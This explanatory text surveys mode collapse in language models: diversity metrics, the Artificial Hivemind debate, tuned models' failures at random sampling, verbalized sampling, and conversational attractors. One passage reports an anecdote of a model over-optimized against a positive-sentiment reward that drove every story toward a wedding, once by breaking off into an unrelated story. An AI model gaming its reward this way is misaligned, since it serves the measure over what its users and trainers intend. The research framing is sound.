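A model can have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers. For example, the model that swaps "Too much water" and "Spider mites" is miscalibrated, but its collision ratio is exactly 1. Later preference training could also narrow the model again, because a reward that favors familiar text would sharpen the new distribution as it did the old one.

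## Measuring similarity within and across models

The collision ratio suits survey answers and other responses that either match or don't. Two poems almost never match word for word, so researchers who study open-ended writing need to measure how similar two texts are. The results for the same responses can depend on which measure they use.

### Four measures of variety

The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number. It measures variety in wording, not ideas, and it falls as the sample grows. If a model answers "Too much water" every time, three responses contain 3 different words out of 9, a score of 0.33, while fifty contain 3 out of 150, a score of 0.02. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) avoided distinct-n because it had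 50 responses from each model and only about three from people.

The Olmo 3 study measures semantic variety by mean embedding distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of responses. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. The number of responses doesn't bias this average, but it rises more slowly as variety grows. With k equally common and completely dissimilar ideas, the distance is about 1 − 1/k in a large sample. Going from two ideas to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going to eight raises it only to 0.875.

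The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, doubles each time the number of such ideas doubles. To compute it, put the similarities between all n responses in an n × n matrix, divide by n and find the eigenvalues λ, which describe how the responses are spread over independent directions. The eigenvalues sum to 1, so they have an entropy, and the score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

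This is an effective number of outputs, equal to n if the n responses are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are identical. For two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the pair counts as 1.38 outputs.

Semantic entropy doesn't require embeddings. A labeler, usually another language model, sorts M responses into groups that express the same idea, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the responses. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives its range as 0, when all the responses are in one group, to log M, when each has its own. Exponentiating it gives an effective number of ideas. The result depends on how finely the labeler divides ideas, for example on whether comparing time to an ocean counts as different from comparing it to a river.

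*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on simulated data and Wikipedia text. The tests varied the number of topics, how evenly texts were spread over the topics, and how different the topics were. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance, the most widely used, on all three tests. Each set contained 10,000 texts, so the ranking may not hold for 50 responses to one prompt.

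### Equal scores for different shapes

Suppose a model expresses two ideas equally often. The entropy is log 2, so the effective number of ideas is 2. Now suppose it expresses one idea 85% of the time and six others 2.5% of the time each. The entropy is 0.138 + 0.553 = 0.691, and the effective number is again 2.0.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a family of scores with an adjustable order q that can distinguish such cases. For labeled ideas with shares p, the effective number of ideas at order q is (Σ pᵠ)^(1/(1−q)). The usual Vendi Score is the limit as q approaches 1. Raising q gives more weight to common ideas and less to rare ones.

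| | Two equal ideas | One dominant idea and six rare ones |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (number of ideas) | 2 | 7 |
| Order 1 (from entropy) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Order 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Infinite order (1 / largest share) | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Average similarity also doesn't show how responses are distributed across ideas. Suppose two responses have a cosine similarity of 0.9 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they don't. The set split equally between two ideas then averages 0.80, and the lopsided set averages 0.85. A model that always gives the same idea, but varies its wording more, could also average 0.85.

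### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models repeat themselves and that different models write strikingly similar responses. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and selected 100 for the similarity measurements. More than 70 models each answered these 100 queries 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The main results cover 25 of the models.

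In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a query exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Rewording the queries lowered similarity only slightly. In a test with 42 models, average similarity was 0.821 for responses to the same wording and 0.781 for responses to paraphrases. Responses also varied only slightly more on queries that people considered more open. Average similarity was 0.800 when at least one of three annotators thought a query had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 otherwise.

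Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models agreed less with the average rating when the responses were of similar quality. They conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. If so, the exponential tilt would turn those spurious gaps in score into large differences in probability. But the drop in agreement is weak evidence for their conclusion, because correlations tend to fall when the range of quality narrows, even if a reward model's errors stay the same size.

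The study didn't include base models, so it can't tell us how much of the similarity comes from post-training.

### How similar is too similar?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null distribution, the range of similarities we would expect if models weren't homogeneous. This is a central objection in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026). Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity between responses to different queries, typically about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to different questions, even if models aren't homogeneous.

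Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at responses that answer the same query with different ideas. They took responses from 43 of the original study's models and separated them by idea in two ways. A clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings of responses to 50 queries, and Claude Fable 5, a language model, labeled the ideas in 100 responses to each of 15 queries.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
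|---|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | n/a | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (model labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same query, any ideas (original study) | n/a | 81% | 61.2% |

A cosine similarity above 0.8 doesn't establish that two responses share an idea. Given one pair of responses with the same idea and one pair with different ideas, the same-idea pair has the higher cosine similarity only about 73% of the time.

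Part of the original effect remains, since the original study's same-query pairs exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough. It may be too high because the 61.2% comes from pairs written by the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from pools that mix models, so each model's own style may explain some of the gap. But if all models share a style, their different ideas will look more alike than different ideas from people would, making the null too high and hiding some of the homogeneity.

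### Rivers, weavers and thieves

The leading example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request "Write a metaphor involving time." Jiang and colleagues plotted responses from 25 models in two dimensions and described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for a metaphor "about time" and had Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to. They had it do the same for 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. Some responses offer several metaphors, so one response can count toward the percentages for more than one image.

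| | Newer models, all responses | Newer models, single metaphors only | Original study's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 750 | 617 | 2,150 |
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Weaving | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of images | 6.2 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Most of the variety reflected in the effective numbers of 6.2 and 7.1 comes from responses that list several metaphors. Only 5 of the 15 newer models wrote such lists. In the original data, one model's 50 brainstorming lists supplied 37% of all comparisons, and without that model the effective number falls to 2.05.

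The river dominates the responses, and no other image comes close. In the original data, the next most common image is a thief, at 4.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this pattern one dominant image with a heavy tail. These shares contradict the original description of two clusters, although values of 1.9 and 2.05 would seem to support it on their own. Under their correction, the responses are more concentrated than two equal clusters would be.

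Time is also an unusually strong example of similarity between responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics chosen in advance. By the model's labels, 68% of the sampled responses about time expressed the most common idea, compared with 23% for nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature.

### How different are different models?

To test whether models are distinguishable, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 responses of 25 models to each query and selected the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If each model wrote in its own way, all 50 might come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses picked at random would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 writers with truly different ideas.

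Mean embedding distance is a clearer measure, because its value for a pool of models is exactly the sum of an average within models and a part due to differences between them. Averaged over the 12 topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the distance is 0.34 for the whole pool and 0.19 within a model. The remaining 0.15, or 44% of the total, comes from differences between models. Switching models therefore adds variety by this measure, although some of it may only reflect format, such as some models' tendency to answer with lists.

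Models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using the 100 Hivemind queries and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ordinary objects. The average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the creativity test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Hivemind queries.

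The decline appeared in all 1,000 reruns with different selections of models. But the creativity test had only ten objects. The researchers also embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so models that had adopted a similar list format could look more alike even if their ideas hadn't converged.

### Changing the prompt

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is too low relative to the most likely one. At a temperature of 2, it produced the 61.2% in the table above. In the version of the paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Jiang and colleagues concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". One sampler's failure can't support this conclusion, especially since Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier human evaluations found no evidence that min-p increases diversity.

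The prompt affected the measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about {topic}" on all 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Each alternative produced more diverse metaphors than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and embedding measures. With the poet prompt, the pool's effective rank, which estimates how many directions the responses span in embedding space, rose from 44 to 120.

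The evidence that prompting increased the number of ideas is weaker. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of responses that the labeler couldn't assign to any idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't assess whether the new metaphors were good.

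### The revised paper

Jiang and colleagues revised *Artificial Hivemind* in October 2026, after the reanalysis appeared, and several of the criticized claims are now milder.

| Subject | Wording or claim that the critics address | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from different queries | A baseline for judging homogeneity | "only a reference for the similarity scale" |
| Time metaphors | "form just two primary clusters" | "two visually prominent regions" |
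| Remedies | Training-level solutions "are needed" | A softer claim about training-level fixes |

The new wording addresses the objection that responses to different queries are a poor null baseline, but it also leaves the 0.8 threshold without a comparison that could show whether models are unusually homogeneous. The description of the metaphors has only partly changed, since the appendix still presents the "time is a river/weaver" dichotomy as a clear pattern.

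### Comparing models with people

Any claim that models narrow human expression needs a comparison with what people write. People have long described time as a river, so models that constantly use this metaphor might be reproducing a common human choice.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after adjusting for response structure.

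Davey and colleagues compared 23 open-weight models with volunteers who had answered the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarities were:

- 0.857 between responses from the same model
- 0.750 between responses from different models
- 0.657 between responses from different people

The first figure applies when many people consult the same model instead of one another. The fairest comparison is between the similarity of different models' answers and the similarity of different people's answers, and the models' were more alike by 0.093. The models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque, where people's answers were. Some small models wrote incoherent text outside English, which lowers similarity without adding useful variety.

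Length is a possible confound, because the models' responses were about four times as long as the people's. Davey and colleagues cut all responses to 500 characters and found nearly the same gap between resampled models and people, both in shared character sequences and in a second embedding space. They didn't repeat this check when comparing different models. Cutting the responses also means comparing the openings of long model responses with mostly complete human answers.

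The study therefore supports the claim that models are more alike than people, but it can't show how concentrated people's ideas are. About three human answers per prompt are enough to estimate the average similarity between people, but not the share who choose the most common idea.

A better baseline would be answers from perhaps 50 different people to each Hivemind query, with the ideas labeled in the same way as those in the models' answers. If 80% of people also compared time to a river, the models would be matching a human habit, whereas if only 30% did, the models would be exaggerating it. Testing base models too would show whether any exaggeration began before or during post-training.

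Collecting such answers has become harder. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

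## Why tuned models fail to draw random samples

Coin flips, random numbers and draws from a stated distribution have a known correct distribution. A fair coin should land heads half the time, for example, whereas nobody knows how often people would compare time to a river. Researchers can therefore measure collapse on these random tasks without a human baseline or a judgment of quality.

In principle, a language model can draw random samples, because the sampler supplies the randomness and the model only has to give each option the right probability. If a user asks for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, "A" should have a probability of 0.7 when the answer begins. After post-training, its probability is often close to 1.

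### Always 42

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, sent each request to GPT-4o in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. For a random integer from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. For an integer from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and for a coin flip, it returned heads in 85%. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

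Stating a distribution in the prompt didn't help:

| Requested distribution | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A, 100% |
| 5 70%, 4 30% | 5, 100% |
| 1 and 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 100% |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | First option, 98% |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | First option, 100% |

GPT-4o's answers did depend on the instructions. The model never gave the forbidden 2, 3 or 4, and when the researchers swapped the percentages for A and B, it switched from always answering A to always answering B.

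Jang and colleagues score each test by the total variation distance between the distribution of the model's answers and the target distribution. A model that always answers A scores 0.30 on the 70/30 target. Because of chance, even a perfect sampler would average about 0.03 over 200 calls on a fair coin and 0.06 on five equally likely options.

### Before and after tuning

Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to see what post-training contributes. They tested the models on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, five equal options and two uneven five-way distributions. They counted a distance of more than 0.20 from the target as a failure.

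| Family | Base, mean distance | Tuned, mean distance | Base failures | Tuned failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The base models weren't reliable samplers either, since all three failed both uneven five-way targets. Tuning helped in one case, cutting Llama's distance on the 70/30 split from 0.15 to 0.02. Mistral's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, so RLHF isn't necessary for the effect.

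In OLMo-2, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage, the mean distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage builds on the one before, so we can't tell from these figures what DPO or RLVR would do alone.

A control suggests that further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the Qwen2.5 base model and adds trillions of tokens of further pretraining. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the tuned model's 0.540.

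A weakness of the comparison between base and tuned models is that only the base models' prompts included three worked examples. Jang and colleagues removed this difference in another test by giving every model the same prompt, with the worked examples. To create the models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the result by a factor α and added it back to the base weights. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 gives a model 25% further in the same direction.

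| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Sampling got worse as the weight change grew, and it kept getting worse when the change was made larger than in the released models. The worked examples account for roughly a quarter of the original gap for Qwen2.5 and almost none of the gap between OLMo-2's base and SFT models.

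### More than sharpening

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) avoids sampling noise by computing the probability of each answer directly. The calculation includes the probability that the model stops after the number, because otherwise the total for "1" would include every answer that starts with a 1.

When asked for a random integer from 1 to 30, the tuned model gave less uniform answers than its untuned counterpart in all 15 pairs. The distance from uniform rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966 out of a possible 0.967. The tuned Gemma model answers 17 with a probability of 0.9996. Top-p sampling at 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the distance, so the sampler isn't the cause.

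These results also show that tuning does more than sharpen the base distribution. Typicality bias alone, for example, would not change which answer is most likely. But in Ansari's data, the tuned model had the same most likely number as the base model in only 3 of 15 pairs. Some base distributions were so flat that their most likely number means little, and the base models had a different prompt. Still, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 0.178, more than five times the uniform rate, and the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993.

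The tuned models seem to favor numbers that look random. When the range was 1 to 100, base models chose multiples of ten about as often as uniform sampling would, while tuned models almost never chose them. People show a similar but weaker bias. Ansari cites four studies in which 1,770 people picked a number from 0 to 9, and 28% of them chose 7.

A likely reason for the collapse is that training normally scores each response separately, so always answering 42 can earn as much reward as choosing evenly, or more if raters prefer numbers that look random. Jang and colleagues propose scoring groups of responses together, so that the reward would depend on variety, but they haven't tested this. Rewards can't explain the increase during OLMo-2's SFT stage, because that stage uses only example responses.

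### The temperature that would fix it

Raising the temperature should in theory undo the collapse. If the logits of two answers differ by g nats, their odds at temperature T are exp(g/T). A 70/30 split requires odds of 7 to 3, so

g/T = log(7/3) = 0.847

With a gap of 14 nats, T must be 14/0.847 = 16.5. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats for GPT-4o on this target, which requires a T of 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which a gap of 14 nats would produce B about once in 1,100 draws.

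At a temperature of 16.5, the sampler would almost always produce nonsense from the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose there are 100,000 other tokens, each 30 nats below "A". At temperature 1, their combined probability is about one in a hundred million. At 16.5, each is 16% as likely as "A", and together they are more than 11,000 times as likely as "A" and "B" combined.

Even if only valid answers were allowed, different targets would need different temperatures. By the same calculation, GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 7 for the three-way target and at least 56 for the five-way one. Temperature also never changes which answer is most likely, so it can't help when the model gives the wrong answer the highest probability.

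In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures of up to 10. The samples still failed statistical tests, and many answers were no longer in a readable format.

### Describing without sampling

Jang and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting GPT-4o on the five targets. Eight asked for one draw per call, with additions such as examples, feedback on earlier failures or step-by-step instructions, and had mean distances between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two asked for a description of the distribution, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities that a program used to draw samples. Both had a mean distance of 0.03.

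This contrast is less surprising than it looks, because the prompt stated the target and the model could describe it by copying. The remaining 0.03 is no more than we would expect from the program's 200 random draws. But the test does establish that GPT-4o's failure to sample doesn't come from misunderstanding the request.

One of the unsuccessful prompts failed because GPT-4o's random numbers covered too narrow a range. The prompt told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it to an answer. For the 70/30 split, the answer was A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o followed this rule correctly, but in 200 calls its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

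Models draw random samples much better when the prompt supplies a random number. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the model is given 0.639 and asked to pick one of seven colors. It multiplies 0.639 by 7 to get about 4.5, rounds down to 4 and, counting from zero, picks the fifth color, purple. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test when they used this method to choose among ten digits. With the number supplied, the model only has to calculate one correct answer, and post-training makes it good at that.

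Letting a model write code to draw the samples can also help, but it isn't always reliable. Gemini's code usually didn't set a random seed, the number that determines a generator's output, and the environment that ran it appeared to start from the same seed every time. The samples became reliable when the prompt asked for a seed based on the current time and the model complied. Seeds that a model invents itself are biased too. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that seed strings written by models contain repeated patterns, and proposes comparing two strings to reduce the resulting bias.

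### Newer models

The failure persists in many models released in 2026, though its severity varies. Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other tuned models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 requests for an integer from 1 to 100, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91%. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls, but its distance from one of the five-way targets was still 0.50.

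In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate calls each. Ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the other passed on one. With 1,000 draws, such tests also reject fairly small errors, but many of the errors were large. Six of the models were also asked to write quiz questions with the correct answer in a random position. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time.

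Predictable choices can also be a security problem. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often a model picks each server would attack the one it picks least. This attack succeeds 75% of the time against a uniform choice, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) asked for six lottery numbers from 1 to 49, which allows almost 14 million possible tickets. In 200 answers, GPT-5.6-luna gave eight different tickets, and it gave one of them 101 times.

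*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that most models generated four-digit PINs almost uniformly. When asked for an integer from −10 to 10, Kimi K2.5 gave varied answers in English but the same answer every time in Chinese. How widely a model spreads probability evidently depends on the wording and format of the request as well as on the model.

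### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues turn the ability to describe distributions into a prompting method called verbalized sampling:

1. Ask the model for several responses, typically five, each with a numerical probability. The prompt can ask for the full range of responses or only for unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.
2. Extract the responses and their probabilities from the output.
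3. If the application needs a single response, have a program pick one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. Make new calls if more responses are needed.

The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to its prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that response is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes, it is a list of five jokes.

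Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt. Semantic variety was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. In a smaller test, people rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
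| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities seems to have helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it had no consistent benefit on simple questions with many answers. When the models could give up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was lower when asked for probabilities than with a plain request for all answers (87.2% vs. 92.8%), while Llama 8B's was slightly higher (93.8% vs. 92.4%).

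The basic method also lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. In larger models, a version that asks for step-by-step thinking before the list improved both quality and variety.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, describing many different people in separate prompts and asking for each person's answer. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distance between the combined answers and those of the real respondents was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o once per question for the whole population's distribution, without personas.

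This is a better test of describing than the stated targets, because the prompt didn't contain the answer. Personas matched to the actual respondents did no better (0.48), so the choice of personas doesn't explain the difference.

In a subset of 100 combinations of persona and question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. One real person might also answer this consistently, but people who share all six characteristics often disagree, and a model that gives them all the same answer loses that disagreement. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

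*CogGym* (2026) found a similar advantage for description with Gemini 3.1 Pro in most of its psychology experiments. But it compared the descriptions with only ten sampled answers per item, and ten draws would give a rough estimate even from a perfect sampler.

### When a description isn't enough

A list of draws can have the right proportions without being random. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten lists of 20 draws from each target and found nearly the same order every time, so taking the first item from each list would give almost no variety. Its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. When they asked for a list of just one draw, the output fully collapsed again. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that random sequences from tuned models most often contain no repetitions, while truly random ones can contain long runs of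 the same outcome.

If the model states probabilities and a program samples from them, the draws are independent. This works well for a survey question with five options. For stories, the program can choose only among the few that the model has written, and calling the model again may produce similar ones.

The stated probabilities can also be wrong. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models for the probabilities that a traveler would choose each of 300 airports. Each model's most likely destinations soon stabilized over repeated requests, but Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five in fewer than 13% of cases. These differing rankings can't all be right, so a model can give consistent probabilities that are inaccurate.

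*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models tended to describe human behavior more accurately than they simulated it by sampling answers, while models trained on behavioral data tended to do the opposite. One of the behaviorally trained models, Centaur-70B, ranked second when its sampled answers were compared with people's and last when it had to state the distribution of people's answers.

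## Attractors in generated text and in model conversations

As a model writes a long text, each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so a slight preference can build up. Some models end long texts and conversations in much the same way even when the starting points are very different.

### Attractors, basins and cycles

The terms "attractor", "basin" and "limit cycle" come from dynamical systems, the mathematics of processes that feed their output back in. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. A limit cycle is an attractor in which the process repeats a sequence of states. For example, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which repeated paraphrasing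 ended with the text alternating between two versions.

Language models don't fit these definitions perfectly. A text only gets longer, so it never returns to the same state. Researchers therefore have to track some feature of it, such as the topic or the latest message. Sampling is also random, so a text can leave an attractor by chance, but researchers can measure how long it stays and how readily it comes back.

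Suppose each sentence either follows a stock template or doesn't. A text outside the template enters it with probability e at each step, and a text inside leaves with probability ℓ. The average stay is 1/ℓ steps, and the long-run share of sentences in the template is e/(e + ℓ). With e = 0.10:

| Chance of leaving per step | Average stay | Still inside after 10 steps | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
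| 0.40 | 2.5 steps | 0.6% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 60% | 67% |

Training that only makes the template harder to leave can therefore more than triple its share of the text.

A response can be very likely without being an attractor. We can check for an attractor with a perturbation test, in which we edit a text and let the model continue. In the tuned houseplant model, "Too much water" has a probability of 0.80. But if we change the first word to "Spider", the model continues with "mites" and never returns to watering. If it still gave overwatering as the cause, that would be evidence of an attractor.

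### Bugs and the number 97

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) reports an early set of perturbation tests, mainly on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked the model whether bugs are real, it gave nearly the same noncommittal answer every time, which ended by saying that the matter was up to the individual.

janus then edited the answer partway through and had the model continue at temperature 0. Changing one word led to almost the same ending. After a stranger edit, which had some people mistaking shadows for substance, the final sentence came back word for word. A further edit did produce an answer saying that bugs are probably real, so the basin had limits. These were a few edits to one answer, which is enough to show that the ending could return but not how often it would.

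Stories showed a similar pattern. When janus asked for internet-style stories about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the narrator kept walking out, even when the model restarted from a later point. Such stories were probably rare in the tuning data, so memorization is unlikely to explain the pattern.

janus found no corresponding attractors in davinci, an untuned model, even at low temperatures. However, davinci probably wasn't the model that OpenAI had tuned to make text-davinci-002, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

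When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42. Small changes to the prompt usually left the favorite number the same, but a completely different prompt often changed it. A favorite number is better described as a probable response than as an attractor, because the answer ends before it can influence any later text. This also applies to the collapsed coin flips and dice rolls in later tests.

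In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF, but later added a correction saying that several credible sources had said OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had said only that its method was similar but slightly different and used the same human feedback data. The observations still stand, but they are evidence that some other form of tuning can produce attractors.

### The wedding parties

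*Mysteries of mode collapse* also contains a second-hand story about a model that OpenAI did train with a reward. Paul Christiano, who had worked there, told janus that the company had accidentally over-optimized a model against a reward for positive sentiment. The prompts all came from a fiction dataset, and every story the model wrote ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

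The exponential tilt can explain this behavior. Suppose a story earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a wedding and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The tilt applies to the rest of an unfinished story as it does to a whole one, because every continuation shares the part already written, so the probability of that part cancels. The tilt multiplies the odds of a wedding by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model would reach a wedding in 1% of continuations, the target reaches one in 99.6%. If we edit the story so that a wedding is ten times less likely under the reference model, the target still reaches one 95.7% of the time.

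A section break can help such a model reach a wedding when the current story has no easy route to one. Based on one anecdote, janus suggests that reward training may first create separate attractors for different prompts, which merge into a single global one as optimization continues.

### Spiritual bliss

Anthropic reported the best-known attractor in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the tests it ran on the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom."

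Between 90% and 100% of these conversations quickly turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. The copies then exchanged profuse thanks, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages containing only blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training.

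Anthropic gave a figure of 90% to 100% only for the turn to consciousness, and said "most" for the cosmic themes. People often apply the higher figure to the whole sequence. Ko and Geiping write that over 90% of conversations reached symbolic communication, and *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum comment, says that about 100% reached the bliss state.

Its word counts come from 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%. Some of the emoji averages are less representative. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation accounted for 2,725 uses, about 91% of the total.

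When the copies could end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. Anthropic also saw the bliss state in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those conversations reached it within 50 turns. This suggests that conversations can reach the state from many starting points, since the tests began with subjects far from spirituality.

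The 13% may depend heavily on the test. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that spiritual declarations were rare in 1,160 simulated conversations of 24 to 64 turns, with no clear difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Since both sets of tests included Opus 4, the gap more likely comes from differences in the scenarios and scoring than from the model.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several generations of Claude, again using 200 self-play conversations per model, each 30 turns long.

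| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation, but the newer models still got stuck in other ways. The share of conversations mainly about consciousness also fell, from 72% for Sonnet 4 to under 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on the model's uncertainty about its own experiences.

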